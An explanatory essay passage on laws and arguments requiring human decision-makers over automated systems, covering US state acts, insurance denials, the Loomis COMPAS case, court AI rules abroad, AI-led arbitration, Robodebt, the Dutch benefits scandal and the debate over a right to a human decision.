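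If a rebuttal succeeds, the act no longer covers the tool, and the applicant loses her rights to an explanation, correction and review. In effect an employer can either have someone judge each case properly at the start and keep a record, or offer a proper review to rejected candidates who ask. Under the second option, Staney reports, the employer must confirm a request for review within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" in it. The first option will generate paperwork, and a form on which recruiters tick "reviewed independently" would be easy to produce. Employers measured how fast recruiters worked, and Staney writes that in 20 years he can't remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how she had reached a decision.

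### California's rules on consumers and dismissals

California's new privacy regulations, which also start on 1 January 2027, apply only when a business uses an automated system's output to make a significant decision about a consumer without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A lender whose staff meet these requirements is not covered, but one whose staff merely sign off on the output must either let customers opt out of the automated process or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

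The regulations cover fewer organisations than Colorado's act. They apply to businesses with annual revenue above roughly $28 million, those that process the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, and those that earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. They don't cover insurance or public benefits. Businesses also don't have to offer an opt-out or appeal for tools that only assess ability for hiring or admission, provided the tools work and don't discriminate unlawfully, so an applicant rejected by such a tool may have no human to appeal to.

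SB 947 fills part of the gap for people who already have a job. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026) states that employers may not rely solely on an automated system to fire or discipline a worker. If software was the primary evaluator, a person must review and corroborate the decision, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), a news report that the senator's office reproduced. Workers also have a right to know that an employer used AI to discipline or fire them, and can request the data behind the decision.

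The corroboration requirement is the strongest part of the act. In the Baltimore warehouse, a supervisor could have satisfied a simple review rule by confirming that the system had logged the required number of warnings. To corroborate a dismissal, she would need evidence besides the log, such as her own observation of the worker or a maintenance record showing that his scanner worked. But an employer can argue that the duty doesn't apply because the score was only one factor among several, not the primary evaluator. McNerney's press release describes the duty more broadly, as covering systems that only assist a decision, and this difference could decide many cases.

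The penalty is small. CDF Labor Law (2026) reports that a violation may cost an employer $500. If the state treated each of the 300 Baltimore dismissals as one violation, the total would be $150,000, a trivial sum for a company of Amazon's size. The Labor Commissioner can also seek remedies such as reinstatement, which would matter far more to most workers than the fine. The act does not cover unionised workers whose contract expressly waives it and protects them from certain uses of AI in other ways.

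SB 947 is the second version of the No Robo Bosses Act. The first, SB 7, passed in September 2025 by 28 votes to 9 in the Senate and 45 to 17 in the Assembly. Law360 reports that it would have required employers to notify workers about automated decisions on hiring, promotion, discipline and termination. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that its notice requirements would burden businesses using even innocuous tools. McNerney introduced SB 947 in response in February 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026), and the version that passed covers only dismissal and discipline. Khan's August description, which includes hiring and promotion, fits an earlier draft. The Senate passed SB 947 by 29 votes to 9, almost the same margin as before, so the governor's objections explain the narrower version better than any change in legislators' views.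 The sponsor, the California Federation of Labor Unions, had to settle for less than it wanted.

### Insurance denials and the doctor's signature

The laws on health insurance respond to two controversies in which doctors or other staff were already involved. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes a system that compared each claim's diagnosis with the tests and treatments the insurer accepted for it. When the two didn't match, the claim went to a doctor, who could sign refusals in batches. Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

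That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time over the two months. At five minutes a claim, the same work would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time. Cigna replied that the system was simple sorting software for mostly low-cost procedures, and that patients had already received the care. That is a reasonable point about the harm, but some patients then had to pay for the care, and a doctor who signs after 1.2 seconds is rubber-stamping.

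The UnitedHealth case concerns care that patients were still receiving. A subsidiary used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients on private Medicare plans would need rehabilitation after leaving hospital. Ross and Herman (2023), in STAT's *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care*, reported that managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted. Staff were allowed to depart from the estimate, but those who often did would miss their targets. The company says it used the tool as a guide and did not base coverage decisions on it.

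Patients' families allege in a class action that about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, and that patients won more than 90% of the appeals against these denials. These figures suggest that a right to review on request protects very few patients, even when the review often goes their way. They don't show that 90% of all denials were wrong, because so few people appeal and those with strong cases are more likely to do so.

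In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the families' claims, holding that federal Medicare law displaced them, but let the claims for breach of contract and bad faith go ahead. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a class action against Cigna proceed. Neither judge decided whether the denials were wrong.

States limit automated health insurance denials in three ways. Washington's SB 5395, which Khan reports became law in 2026, requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a benefit. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a physician or other qualified clinician to decide whether care is medically necessary, and the software must consider the patient's own history and circumstances, not only group data. Texas bans automated denials outright.

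A doctor had signed every refusal in Cigna's batches, so a dispute under Washington's law would be about whether 1.2 seconds amounts to a review. California's law would be harder to satisfy, because nobody can consider a patient's circumstances that quickly. Under the Texas ban, the doctor's speed would probably not matter if software produced any part of the refusal. The ban is the easiest of the three laws to enforce, but it would also stop an insurer from using software that is more accurate than its doctors. All three laws focus on refusals and let insurers automate approvals, which keeps costs down and gives patients with straightforward claims quick answers.

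These state insurance laws apply to fewer patients than their wording suggests. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating private Medicare plans, including the ones in the UnitedHealth case. It also exempts employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves from state insurance law, and most Americans with health insurance through a job are covered this way.

### Enforcement by officials

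A tenant or worker who thinks a deployer has broken one of the new acts generally has to persuade an official to act. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce SB 26-189, which treats a violation as a deceptive trade practice and creates no new right for individuals to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must give the deployer 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before taking action. In California, the Labor Commissioner enforces SB 947. Consumers can sue under the state's privacy act only over certain data breaches, not over automated decisions.

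Jurors will therefore rarely hear a case brought under these acts, though they may hear related ones. A rejected applicant in Colorado can sue for discrimination under older laws, and SB 26-189 sets out how courts should divide the fault between the software's developer and its deployer. An employer's records of its human review could become evidence in such a case.

Enforcement by officials also depends on their priorities and budgets. Crenshaw reports that Colorado's attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjust, and complains that the promise doesn't bind him. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to challenge the 2024 law, and Staney reports that a court order now blocks enforcement of the act until two weeks after the judge rules. The duties still begin on 1 January, so Colorado firms must decide how much to spend on compliance while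 enforcement is blocked.

### The federal position

The Trump administration wants to replace state AI laws with a single, lighter national standard. An executive order of December 2025 criticised Colorado's 2024 act and instructed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also sought to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considers onerous, and called for federal legislation to override those laws.

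An executive order can't repeal a state statute. Overriding one takes an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit, and Congress has been reluctant to act. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. When Zweifel-Keegan compared the Colorado act and California's privacy regulations in late November 2026, both were still due to take effect on 1 January 2027. A federal statute could displace them, depending on its wording. A ban on state laws that regulate AI models might not affect SB 947, which governs how employers dismiss people, but a ban on state rules for automated decisions would override it.

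## What courts reserve for human judges

Courts use software for much of their work, but the law usually requires a person to find the facts, decide on bail, pass sentence and give the final judgment. Using a program to look up precedents or schedule hearings causes little controversy. Drafting is harder to classify, because a judge who signs a machine's draft has formally given the judgment but may have adopted the draft's reasoning along with its wording.

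The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* lists software that drafts judgments among its examples of high-risk AI under the EU AI Act. From December 2027, a court that uses such software will need a trained person to oversee it. According to the Act's *Recital 61* (2024), the high-risk category for the administration of justice excludes "purely ancillary administrative activities", such as removing names from published judgments, because they don't affect the outcome of a case.

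### State v. Loomis

The best-known American case concerns a risk score. Wisconsin prosecutors alleged that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, which together carried up to 17 and a half years in prison. The sentencing judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending from a defendant's criminal file and an interview. Loomis scored as high risk on all three of the program's scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized", according to the state supreme court's 2016 opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*.

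Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, kept the weights secret, so he couldn't check whether the score was accurate. The score also described a group of similar offenders instead of him, and it took his sex into account.

The court rejected all three arguments. On the first, it said Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his record that accompanied the score, including his 12 previous arrests, and could argue that other evidence pointed to a lower risk. The CJEU now requires more than that for credit scores, so a customer refused a €10 phone contract in Austria has a stronger right to an explanation than Loomis had when he faced prison. On the second, the Wisconsin court expected judges to depart from the score when it didn't fit the defendant, as the state's corrections department expects its staff to do in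 about 10% of cases. On the third, it accepted that including sex makes the predictions more accurate.

But the court also limited what judges may do with a score. They may consider it, but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It can't be the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing a COMPAS score must state these limits and warn the judge that:

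- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the program weighs its factors.
- The scores can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody has yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring.
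- Northpointe developed it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

### When the judge follows the score anyway

The ruling did not change Loomis's sentence. His judge had cited the score when ruling out probation, which comes close to using it to decide on prison, but the supreme court accepted the judge's later statement that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without it. A defendant who thinks a judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, and usually only the judge knows what influenced the sentence. Colorado's new rules put the equivalent burden on the employer, not the applicant.

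The duty to give independent reasons is also easy to meet. COMPAS bases its risk scores largely on criminal history, so a defendant with a high score will often have a record that could justify a harsh sentence by itself. A judge could follow the score in every case and still write reasons that survive an appeal. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor, said in ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* that, all else being equal, a high score makes someone much less likely to get the minimum sentence or avoid prison, whatever warnings the judge receives.

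One concurring justice stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. An appeal court has only the transcript, where considering the tool and relying on it can look the same. Another concurring justice, Shirley Abrahamson, wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would be harder to fake. She also complained that her court didn't understand COMPAS. The lawyers on both sides could answer few of the court's questions about it, and the court had turned down Northpointe's offer of a brief.

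The limits still have some value because a judge can no longer openly base a prison sentence on the score alone, and the warnings give defence lawyers a list of objections to raise. Researchers have studied how often judges depart from scores, mostly in bail hearings.

### Rules in Virginia, Europe, China and Colombia

Virginia's HB 1642, codified in the Code of Virginia as *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), requires the responsible official to make all decisions on pre-trial detention, prosecution, adjudication, sentencing, probation, parole and rehabilitation. It prohibits making any of these decisions "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". Defendants may challenge a machine's recommendation, but only in ways the law already permits.

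The bill's sponsor, Cliff Hayes, told WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025) that he wanted to prevent "over-reliance" on these tools. According to VPAP (2025), a site that tracks Virginia politics, the version that first passed the House barred officials from using an AI recommendation as the sole basis for a decision. The enacted text doesn't contain that ban. A parole official who signs after reading only the score would have violated the House version, but he arguably complies with the enacted law because he was involved and the decision was formally his.

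The AI Act has a similar gap. The statement that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity" appears only in a non-binding recital. The binding duties are the general ones on human oversight, and a person who is merely able to step in can meet them.

China's rule has the firmest wording of the four. Article 5 of the Supreme People's Court's *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) forbids AI from deciding any case in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. Most arguments for human review depend at least partly on the machine's mistakes, but this rule would apply even to a machine that made none. The rule also gives judges the right to refuse AI assistance and leaves them accountable for the result.

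Yet the same document urges courts to use AI to review evidence, find similar cases, draft documents and flag decisions that deviate from the usual standard. Courts in Shenzhen have built it into filing, document review, hearings and drafting, and China Daily (2025) reports that preparing a document there now takes under five minutes instead of an hour. A Shenzhen judge is free to rewrite the draft, but if her court comes to expect the faster pace, she will have little time to do so and could become a moral crumple zone, answerable for reasoning she barely had time to read. Li Bin, a Beijing lawyer, raises a similar concern in Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026), urging judges to examine the details of a case themselves and not rely solely on AI summaries. Chinese courts have also begun to regulate lawyers' use of AI. In 2025 the Xiamen Maritime Court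 required lawyers to disclose it and issued guidelines for litigants, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice.

Colombia's Constitutional Court applied such a principle to a judge who had used ChatGPT. The case was about an autistic boy whose health insurer had charged him fees for his treatment. A first judge ruled in the boy's favour in December 2022. In January 2023 an appeal judge upheld that ruling and copied ChatGPT's answers to several legal questions into the judgment. The Corte Constitucional de Colombia's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) found that the judge, not the AI, had decided the appeal, because he had set out his position, the relevant law and a precedent, and had resolved the case, before he turned to ChatGPT. The Court found that he had not been transparent enough but let the decision stand. It then listed twelve principles for judges, including human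 control and "non-substitution of human rationality", and ordered the judiciary's governing council to publish a guide within four months.

The Court's test is sensible, since a judge who decides before consulting ChatGPT can't have delegated the decision to it. But the Court inferred when the judge had decided from the order of paragraphs in the judgment, so a judge who consulted ChatGPT first and wrote the paragraphs in the same order would also have passed.

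### Arbitration by consent

In arbitration, the parties agree to have someone other than a court settle their dispute in private, and courts will normally enforce the result. Since the arbitrator's power comes from the parties' consent, they could in principle agree to a machine arbitrator. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large non-profit provider, has moved partway toward machine arbitration.

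Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant pays $2,500 and both sides file their documents online. The AI summarises the claims and evidence, and the parties can comment on its summaries. It also selects the human arbitrator from the association's roster, although a party can object on grounds such as bias. The AI then drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it before signing, normally within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

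The American Arbitration Association insists that a human always decides the case when parties use its *AI Arbitrator*, but its rules have the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI. Both are accurate in a sense, because no award exists until the human arbitrator signs it. But the parties never see the AI's draft, and they agree not to call the arbitrator to testify in court. A losing party therefore has little chance of learning whether she rewrote the draft or approved it after two minutes. The association could answer much of this concern by publishing how often its arbitrators change a draft.

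The service still takes only a narrow range of cases. It opened in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone (American Arbitration Association, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025), and now also takes commercial cases of the same kind. Nobody testifies, so the AI never has to judge whether a witness is lying. The association advertises savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time. It had earlier told Bloomberg Government that cases could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, roughly twice the time savings it now advertises (*Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*).

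Both sides must agree to use the AI. If the respondent refuses, a case that already falls under the association's jurisdiction goes to ordinary arbitration. This is a strong safeguard for a builder and a developer who can weigh the savings. The right to refuse will matter more if the association expands into employment and consumer disputes, as it expects to. An employee who accepted an arbitration clause on her first day had little choice, so she needs to keep a separate right to refuse the AI once a dispute arises.

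In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitral award because the arbitrator had delegated his decision-making to AI. The August 2025 award, which dismissed a claim by an association of care homes, cited three court cases, an academic article and another arbitral award, none of which existed, according to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning. The judge didn't ban AI, and his guidelines for drafting awards also apply to judicial decisions, according to BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026).

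The invented sources revealed that the arbitrator had delegated work to an AI. If the AI had cited real cases correctly, the care homes would probably never have known. As models make fewer such errors, parties will find it harder to prove delegation, even if it becomes more common.

### Whether constitutions already require a human

Some of these rules would be unnecessary if a constitution already required human judges, and many constitutions can be read that way. The US Constitution lets federal judges hold office "during good Behaviour" and protects their salaries, and Germany's Basic Law entrusts judicial power to judges. The people who wrote these provisions plainly assumed that judges would be human. But like the delegates who wrote the 1949 road traffic convention, they weren't choosing between people and software, so a court would have to decide whether the provisions require human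 judges.

American due process doctrine gives less support for requiring a human judge than one might expect. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards against the government's interest, including cost. If software made fewer errors than a judge, this test could favour the software. In *Shadwick v. City of Tampa* (1972), the US Supreme Court let municipal clerks with no legal training issue certain arrest warrants because they were neutral and able to judge whether there was probable cause. That standard could be used to argue for warrant software, though the justices were only comparing clerks with other officials.

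A better argument for human judges comes from *Loomis*, where the Wisconsin court thought that a sentence determined by a COMPAS score might violate the right to an individualised sentence. The court objected to the use of group data, but human judges also generalise from past defendants, and a newer system that read the whole file and responded to the defendant's own circumstances might avoid the objection.

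The right to a jury is the strongest basis for requiring human decision-makers. When the Supreme Court allowed six-person juries in *Williams v. Florida* (1970), it said juries are valuable because they put the common-sense judgment of laypeople between the accused and the accuser. A machine can't be a layperson, however accurate it is. Under *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), a jury must also find any fact, other than a previous conviction, that raises the maximum sentence. But the right doesn't cover bail or most sentencing choices below that maximum, and defendants can waive it, as Loomis did by pleading guilty.

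Outside the United States, the right to a "natural judge", which guarantees that a lawfully appointed judge will hear the case, may also reserve decisions for humans. In *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural*, Losano (2026) asks whether a judge may use AI to write a judgment at all, and whether the judge or the program's maker is responsible for the AI's errors. The Colombian court's reasoning implies that a decision by ChatGPT itself would have been invalid, but the court didn't have to rule on one.

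Courts would probably find that a law replacing criminal trial judges with software violates these guarantees. The guarantees are much less likely to help a defendant whose judge signs whatever the software recommends, because courts have said very little about how much of a decision the judge must make personally.

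## The case that people have a right to a human decision

Most laws that require a human decision-maker don't state the purpose of having one. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, the fullest critique of the idea, found little evidence of the concerns that led Europe to adopt its 1995 rule. Lawyers and philosophers have since offered reasons, each of which would justify a somewhat different law. It isn't enough to show that people prefer dealing with people, because not every preference deserves to become a right, as Yuval Shany, an international lawyer at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, concedes in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*. A defender of the right has to show that a machine's decision would wrong someone, or would expose them to a wrong that a person would have prevented.

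### The case nobody foresaw

Catherine Taylor could not get federal housing assistance in Arkansas because an automated background check, which drew on data from the web, wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil told the story in a 2016 book. Huq, who rejects a right to a human decision, treats it as perhaps the most powerful example in favor of such a right.

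A person can look for information that software was not given, for instance by phoning the applicant, and can notice that a criminal record belongs to somebody else. A person can also see when applying a sensible rule would produce a result that its makers would not have wanted. It is reasonable to stop unemployment benefit after a missed interview, for example, but not if the claimant was in an ambulance that morning. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the common premise that human judgment is so flawed that machines are bound to improve on it. They argue that this premise leaves out the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people.

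This argument depends heavily on the reviewer's employer, who must give her time and permission to look beyond the file. It also weakens as software improves. The scoring systems of 2020 mostly worked from a fixed list of inputs, while a current language model can read a letter about an ambulance and identify why it matters.

### Reasons, and someone to answer back to

An official who takes away a person's benefit or liberty owes that person reasons. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whom Huq quotes, describes giving reasons as "a way of opening a conversation rather than forestalling one". *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas 2024) begins its discussion of AI judges with a passage from Plato about two doctors, one who persuades the patient as he treats him and one who simply treats him. Plato's speaker thinks the first is by far the better doctor. Both may cure the disease,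 but only the first considers the patient's agreement worth having.

An explanation is worth more if the person can act on it. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) argues that explaining a court's software is valuable largely because it lets the parties contest the output. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, to supplement general regulation of AI systems. Neither argument strictly requires a human to hear the challenge, since software could explain a refusal, read the applicant's reply and change its answer.

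Some defenders think that would still fall short. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* argues against AI judges on the ground that we expect a judge to reach the right result for the right reason. It holds that an AI judge's rationale will be deficient, even when lawyers can't tell its work from a human's, because the AI works from statistical correlations and causal inferences. A judge who found for a tenant because tenants usually win such cases would have given a bad reason, even if this tenant deserved to win. The argument's weak point is the claim that AI must always reason this way. Human judges also decide partly on hunches and write the reasons afterwards.

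*Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), an article on the Australian public law site AUSPUBLAW, describes a tool planned in Nevada to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. The tool reads the hearing transcript and the evidence and drafts a recommendation, which a human referee then signs or revises. If the referee signs after five minutes, the explanation may not contain the reasons that persuaded her, though it may well be clearer than one a tired referee would have written.

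### Someone who has to answer for it

When an official makes a bad decision, a court can question her, her employer can discipline her, and she may feel ashamed. None of this works on software, and it is hard to tell which of the people behind the software is responsible. Shany (2025), in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, calls this the "many hands" problem. Designers, developers, sellers and users all contribute to a harm, and each can blame the others. Requiring one person to make the decision gives the victim someone to hold responsible.

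*The Algorithm and the Tribunal* (Meliniotis, 2026) applies a similar idea to building disputes, asking whether English courts should enforce a fully autonomous AI's ruling if both sides had agreed to it. Meliniotis argues that adjudication is a human practice of responsible judgment, and that the state should enforce only the results of that practice. He sees this, rather than technical weakness, as the real difficulty. On this view, the American Arbitration Association is right to have a person sign each award, but a signature alone would not be enough.

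A legislature could also make someone answerable without putting a person into each decision. It could hold the agency or company strictly liable, so that it pays for every wrongful refusal, whether a person or software made it. This may work better for a victim who wants compensation, since a caseworker has little money. The caseworker may also have had little control over the decision, and holding her responsible would then make her a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system's failure. The argument from accountability therefore supports either human decision-makers with real control or strict liability for those who deploy the software. It does not support requiring a person merely to sign off on the software's decision.

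### Being judged by something that cannot understand you

The argument from dignity concerns the relationship between the person who decides and the person who lives with the result. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that a machine's decision can be an injustice even when human experts agree that it was right. Building on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's account of respect, the paper holds that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, respect for her requires a moral agent to own the decision, as a judge has to live with having sent a man to prison. Software can't do that. The paper also holds that people who hand such decisions to machines damage their own dignity.

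Shany adds that software reduces people from moral agents to a technical set of data, and that some people will find it humiliating to be under a machine's authority. Lefley's *AI in the Courtroom* uses dignity to interpret the fair-trial guarantee in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. She argues that dignity includes protection from dehumanisation. If so, the article may already contain a right to a human judge.

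Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, two American law professors, make a more political argument they call role-reversibility. They hold that in a liberal democracy, those who exercise judgment should be "vulnerable, reciprocally, to its processes and effects". A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft could one day stand trial before a jury herself, and a judge lives under the law she applies, so both have reason to take the process seriously, whereas software is never a defendant. A review in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, reads the argument as one about dignity and explains that a robot judge can't experience punishment as a human would.

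That last point could be a prediction that vulnerable judges take more care, in which case a sufficiently careful machine would resolve the concern. A stronger and more distinctive reading is that citizens are equals only if they judge one another, in which case no improvement in software would help, because software isn't a citizen.

It also counts against many human decisions. A judge with a secure salary is unlikely to face eviction, and an immigration officer who is a citizen will never face deportation from her own country. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could accept this and say that such decisions are already less democratic than a jury's. Their argument fits juries best and criminal judges fairly well. It barely applies to a bank that refuses a loan, since the bank isn't exercising judgment on behalf of fellow citizens.

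### Shany's argument from human rights law

Shany, a lawyer, asks whether a right to a human decision is becoming an international human right. Such a right would belong to everyone, nobody could lose it, and states would have to protect it against companies as well as officials. It would have to be a new right, because existing rights to privacy, free expression and due process cover it poorly.

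*The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision* (Shany, 2023) tests the proposed right against the history of earlier human rights. Advocates won recognition for those rights by making moral claims, analysing a problem that the right would address, and showing broad political support. Lawmakers have made many moral claims for the right to a human decision, including worries about arbitrary power, discrimination and the replacement of people by their "data shadows". They have also analysed the problem, pointing to how fast AI is spreading.

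In *From digital rights to international human rights*, Shany cited the growing number of laws and treaties as political support for the right to a human decision. He traced the idea from France's 1978 law to China's 2021 law on personal information and an African Union convention that came into force in June 2023. When he wrote in December of that year, a Council of Europe convention had 31 of the 38 ratifications it needed. He concluded that the right was well on its way to recognition.

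Shany's later proposal would apply the right to decisions on matters such as immigration status, welfare, jobs, credit and health treatment, including recommendations that officials routinely follow. States could satisfy it by providing effective human oversight or an accessible appeal to a person who can properly reconsider the decision. They could still automate tax calculations and parking tickets. Shany thinks the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR are too generous for a human right, and he would not let consent justify purely automated decisions in criminal cases or life-and-death medical cases. Otherwise, he thinks people who clearly prefer an automated decision should generally be able to choose one, with safeguards.

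The treaties are good evidence that governments find the idea acceptable, but weaker evidence that it is justified. Shany says his criteria describe how rights have gained recognition and do not show which rights deserve it. Many of the texts also follow the European model, so they are not independent endorsements. One document Shany relied on in 2023, the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, has since been abandoned. According to *The right to human decision*, a 2026 conference paper, political bodies with jurisdiction over most of the world's people have endorsed some version of the right, with relatively little public attention.

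### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Two government scandals are often cited as proof that people need a human decision-maker. In Australia, the benefit a person could claim depended on what she earned each fortnight. From 2016 an automated scheme, soon known as Robodebt, compared the earnings people had reported with annual income figures from the tax office. Where it had no fortnightly figures, it spread the annual income evenly across the fortnights.

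A student might have earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost his job and honestly claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging would show him earning A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which he had reported no income, so he would appear to have hidden A$13,000. The agency expected people in his position to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years before.

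When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the invalid debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that. In July 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the law, and that the scheme went ahead without a change in the law.

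Taking people out of the process caused some of the harm. Officers had previously investigated discrepancies themselves, which limited them to roughly 20,000 cases a year, while the automated scheme could send that many letters in a week. An officer who had to ask the student's employer for his dates of work would also have found the mistake.

But averaging was unlawful whether a person or a computer did it, and human review did catch it. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled several times that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept using averages. It conceded the point only in November 2019, after Deanna Amato had challenged her debt in the Federal Court. For more than two years, then, a right to a human decision helped only the few people who used it.

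People were involved throughout when the Dutch tax authority accused parents of fraud and made them repay childcare benefits, in some cases tens of thousands of euros. Under its all-or-nothing rule, a parent who couldn't prove she had paid her full share of the childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit, even if the shortfall was small. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims.

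In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded in its report *Unprecedented Injustice* that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts, which had upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years. The government resigned the following month.

Software did contribute. From 2013 a risk model chose applications for officials to check by hand, and it gave higher risk scores to applicants without Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed these cases, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that they received no explanation of why the model had picked them. They also had to apply a rule that their superiors interpreted as leaving no room for leniency.

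In both countries the bad rule did more harm than the absence of a human decision-maker. Robodebt still supports requiring a person to work on each case, because that requirement would have kept the scheme small. The Dutch case supports giving officials discretion, since an official free to consider whether a €200 shortfall justified a €10,000 demand might have refused to issue the demand. The Dutch case is also strong evidence against any law that requires only that a person be involved.

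### Huq's objections and the replies

Huq considers only high-volume decisions by the state, such as those on bail and benefits, where there is enough past data to make good predictions. He thinks machines will often make fewer errors than people in these decisions. He argues that the Catherine Taylor story leaves out people whom the machine rightly refused. These people, whom he calls Elizabeth Taylors, also appeal, and some will persuade the reviewer.

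Suppose software refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. Forty of the 50 appeal, along with 160 people it rightly refused. If the reviewer gets 80% of these appeals right, she reverses 32 wrong refusals but also wrongly approves 32 people, so the total number of errors is still 50. The real figures could be better or worse, and later studies of reviewers give some indication of them. Huq's own example comes from American sentencing. After the Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom in 2005 to depart from sentencing guidelines, the differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, in some places almost doubling.

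The best reply is that these errors aren't equally bad. Criminal law accepts that some guilty people will go free to protect the innocent, and a welfare system may reasonably prefer paying 32 ineligible people to turning away 32 who can't pay the rent. This reply is weaker where a wrong approval can do great harm, as in bail cases, where Huq points out that it may lead to a serious violent crime.

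He also argues that if software misses a relevant fact, the government should improve the software, since correcting one case at a time leaves everyone else with the defect. Carney's rulings show that he is right. But designers have to learn which facts they missed, and complaints are one way to find out. Kaminski and Urban's combination of individual challenges and general regulation seems better than either alone.

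Huq observes that the state often acts without giving reasons. Police stop people in the street, and the Supreme Court declines most cases, without explanation. He adds that a system's designers have already put human reasons into it through their choice of goals and data. These arguments are less convincing, because bad practice in some areas doesn't show that a claimant should go without reasons in her own case, and a designer's reasons for using a model are not about her.

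Huq objects more sharply to the dignity argument, saying that a human decision can itself be humiliating because a powerful stranger examines the person's failings and may dislike her. A welfare claimant might feel less judged by a machine. Huq suspects that the demand for a human is "little more than an aesthetic preference", one that today's children may not share. Law professor Cary Coglianese largely agrees with him in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, and thinks the public may eventually call for machine decisions instead.

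This objection is strong against making everyone see an official, but much weaker against letting people choose, because a claimant who dreads the interview can stay with the software. It also doesn't answer the argument in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, where the injustice doesn't depend on how the person feels.

Instead of a right to a human decision, Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which courts could enforce. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed data, must meet the industry's usual performance standards, and must respect due process, privacy and equality. He would not let machines make decisions for which no suitable data or measure exists, or decisions with an ethical element. He thinks much of what courts decide has an ethical element, so his view of criminal trials is closer to his opponents' than the dispute suggests.

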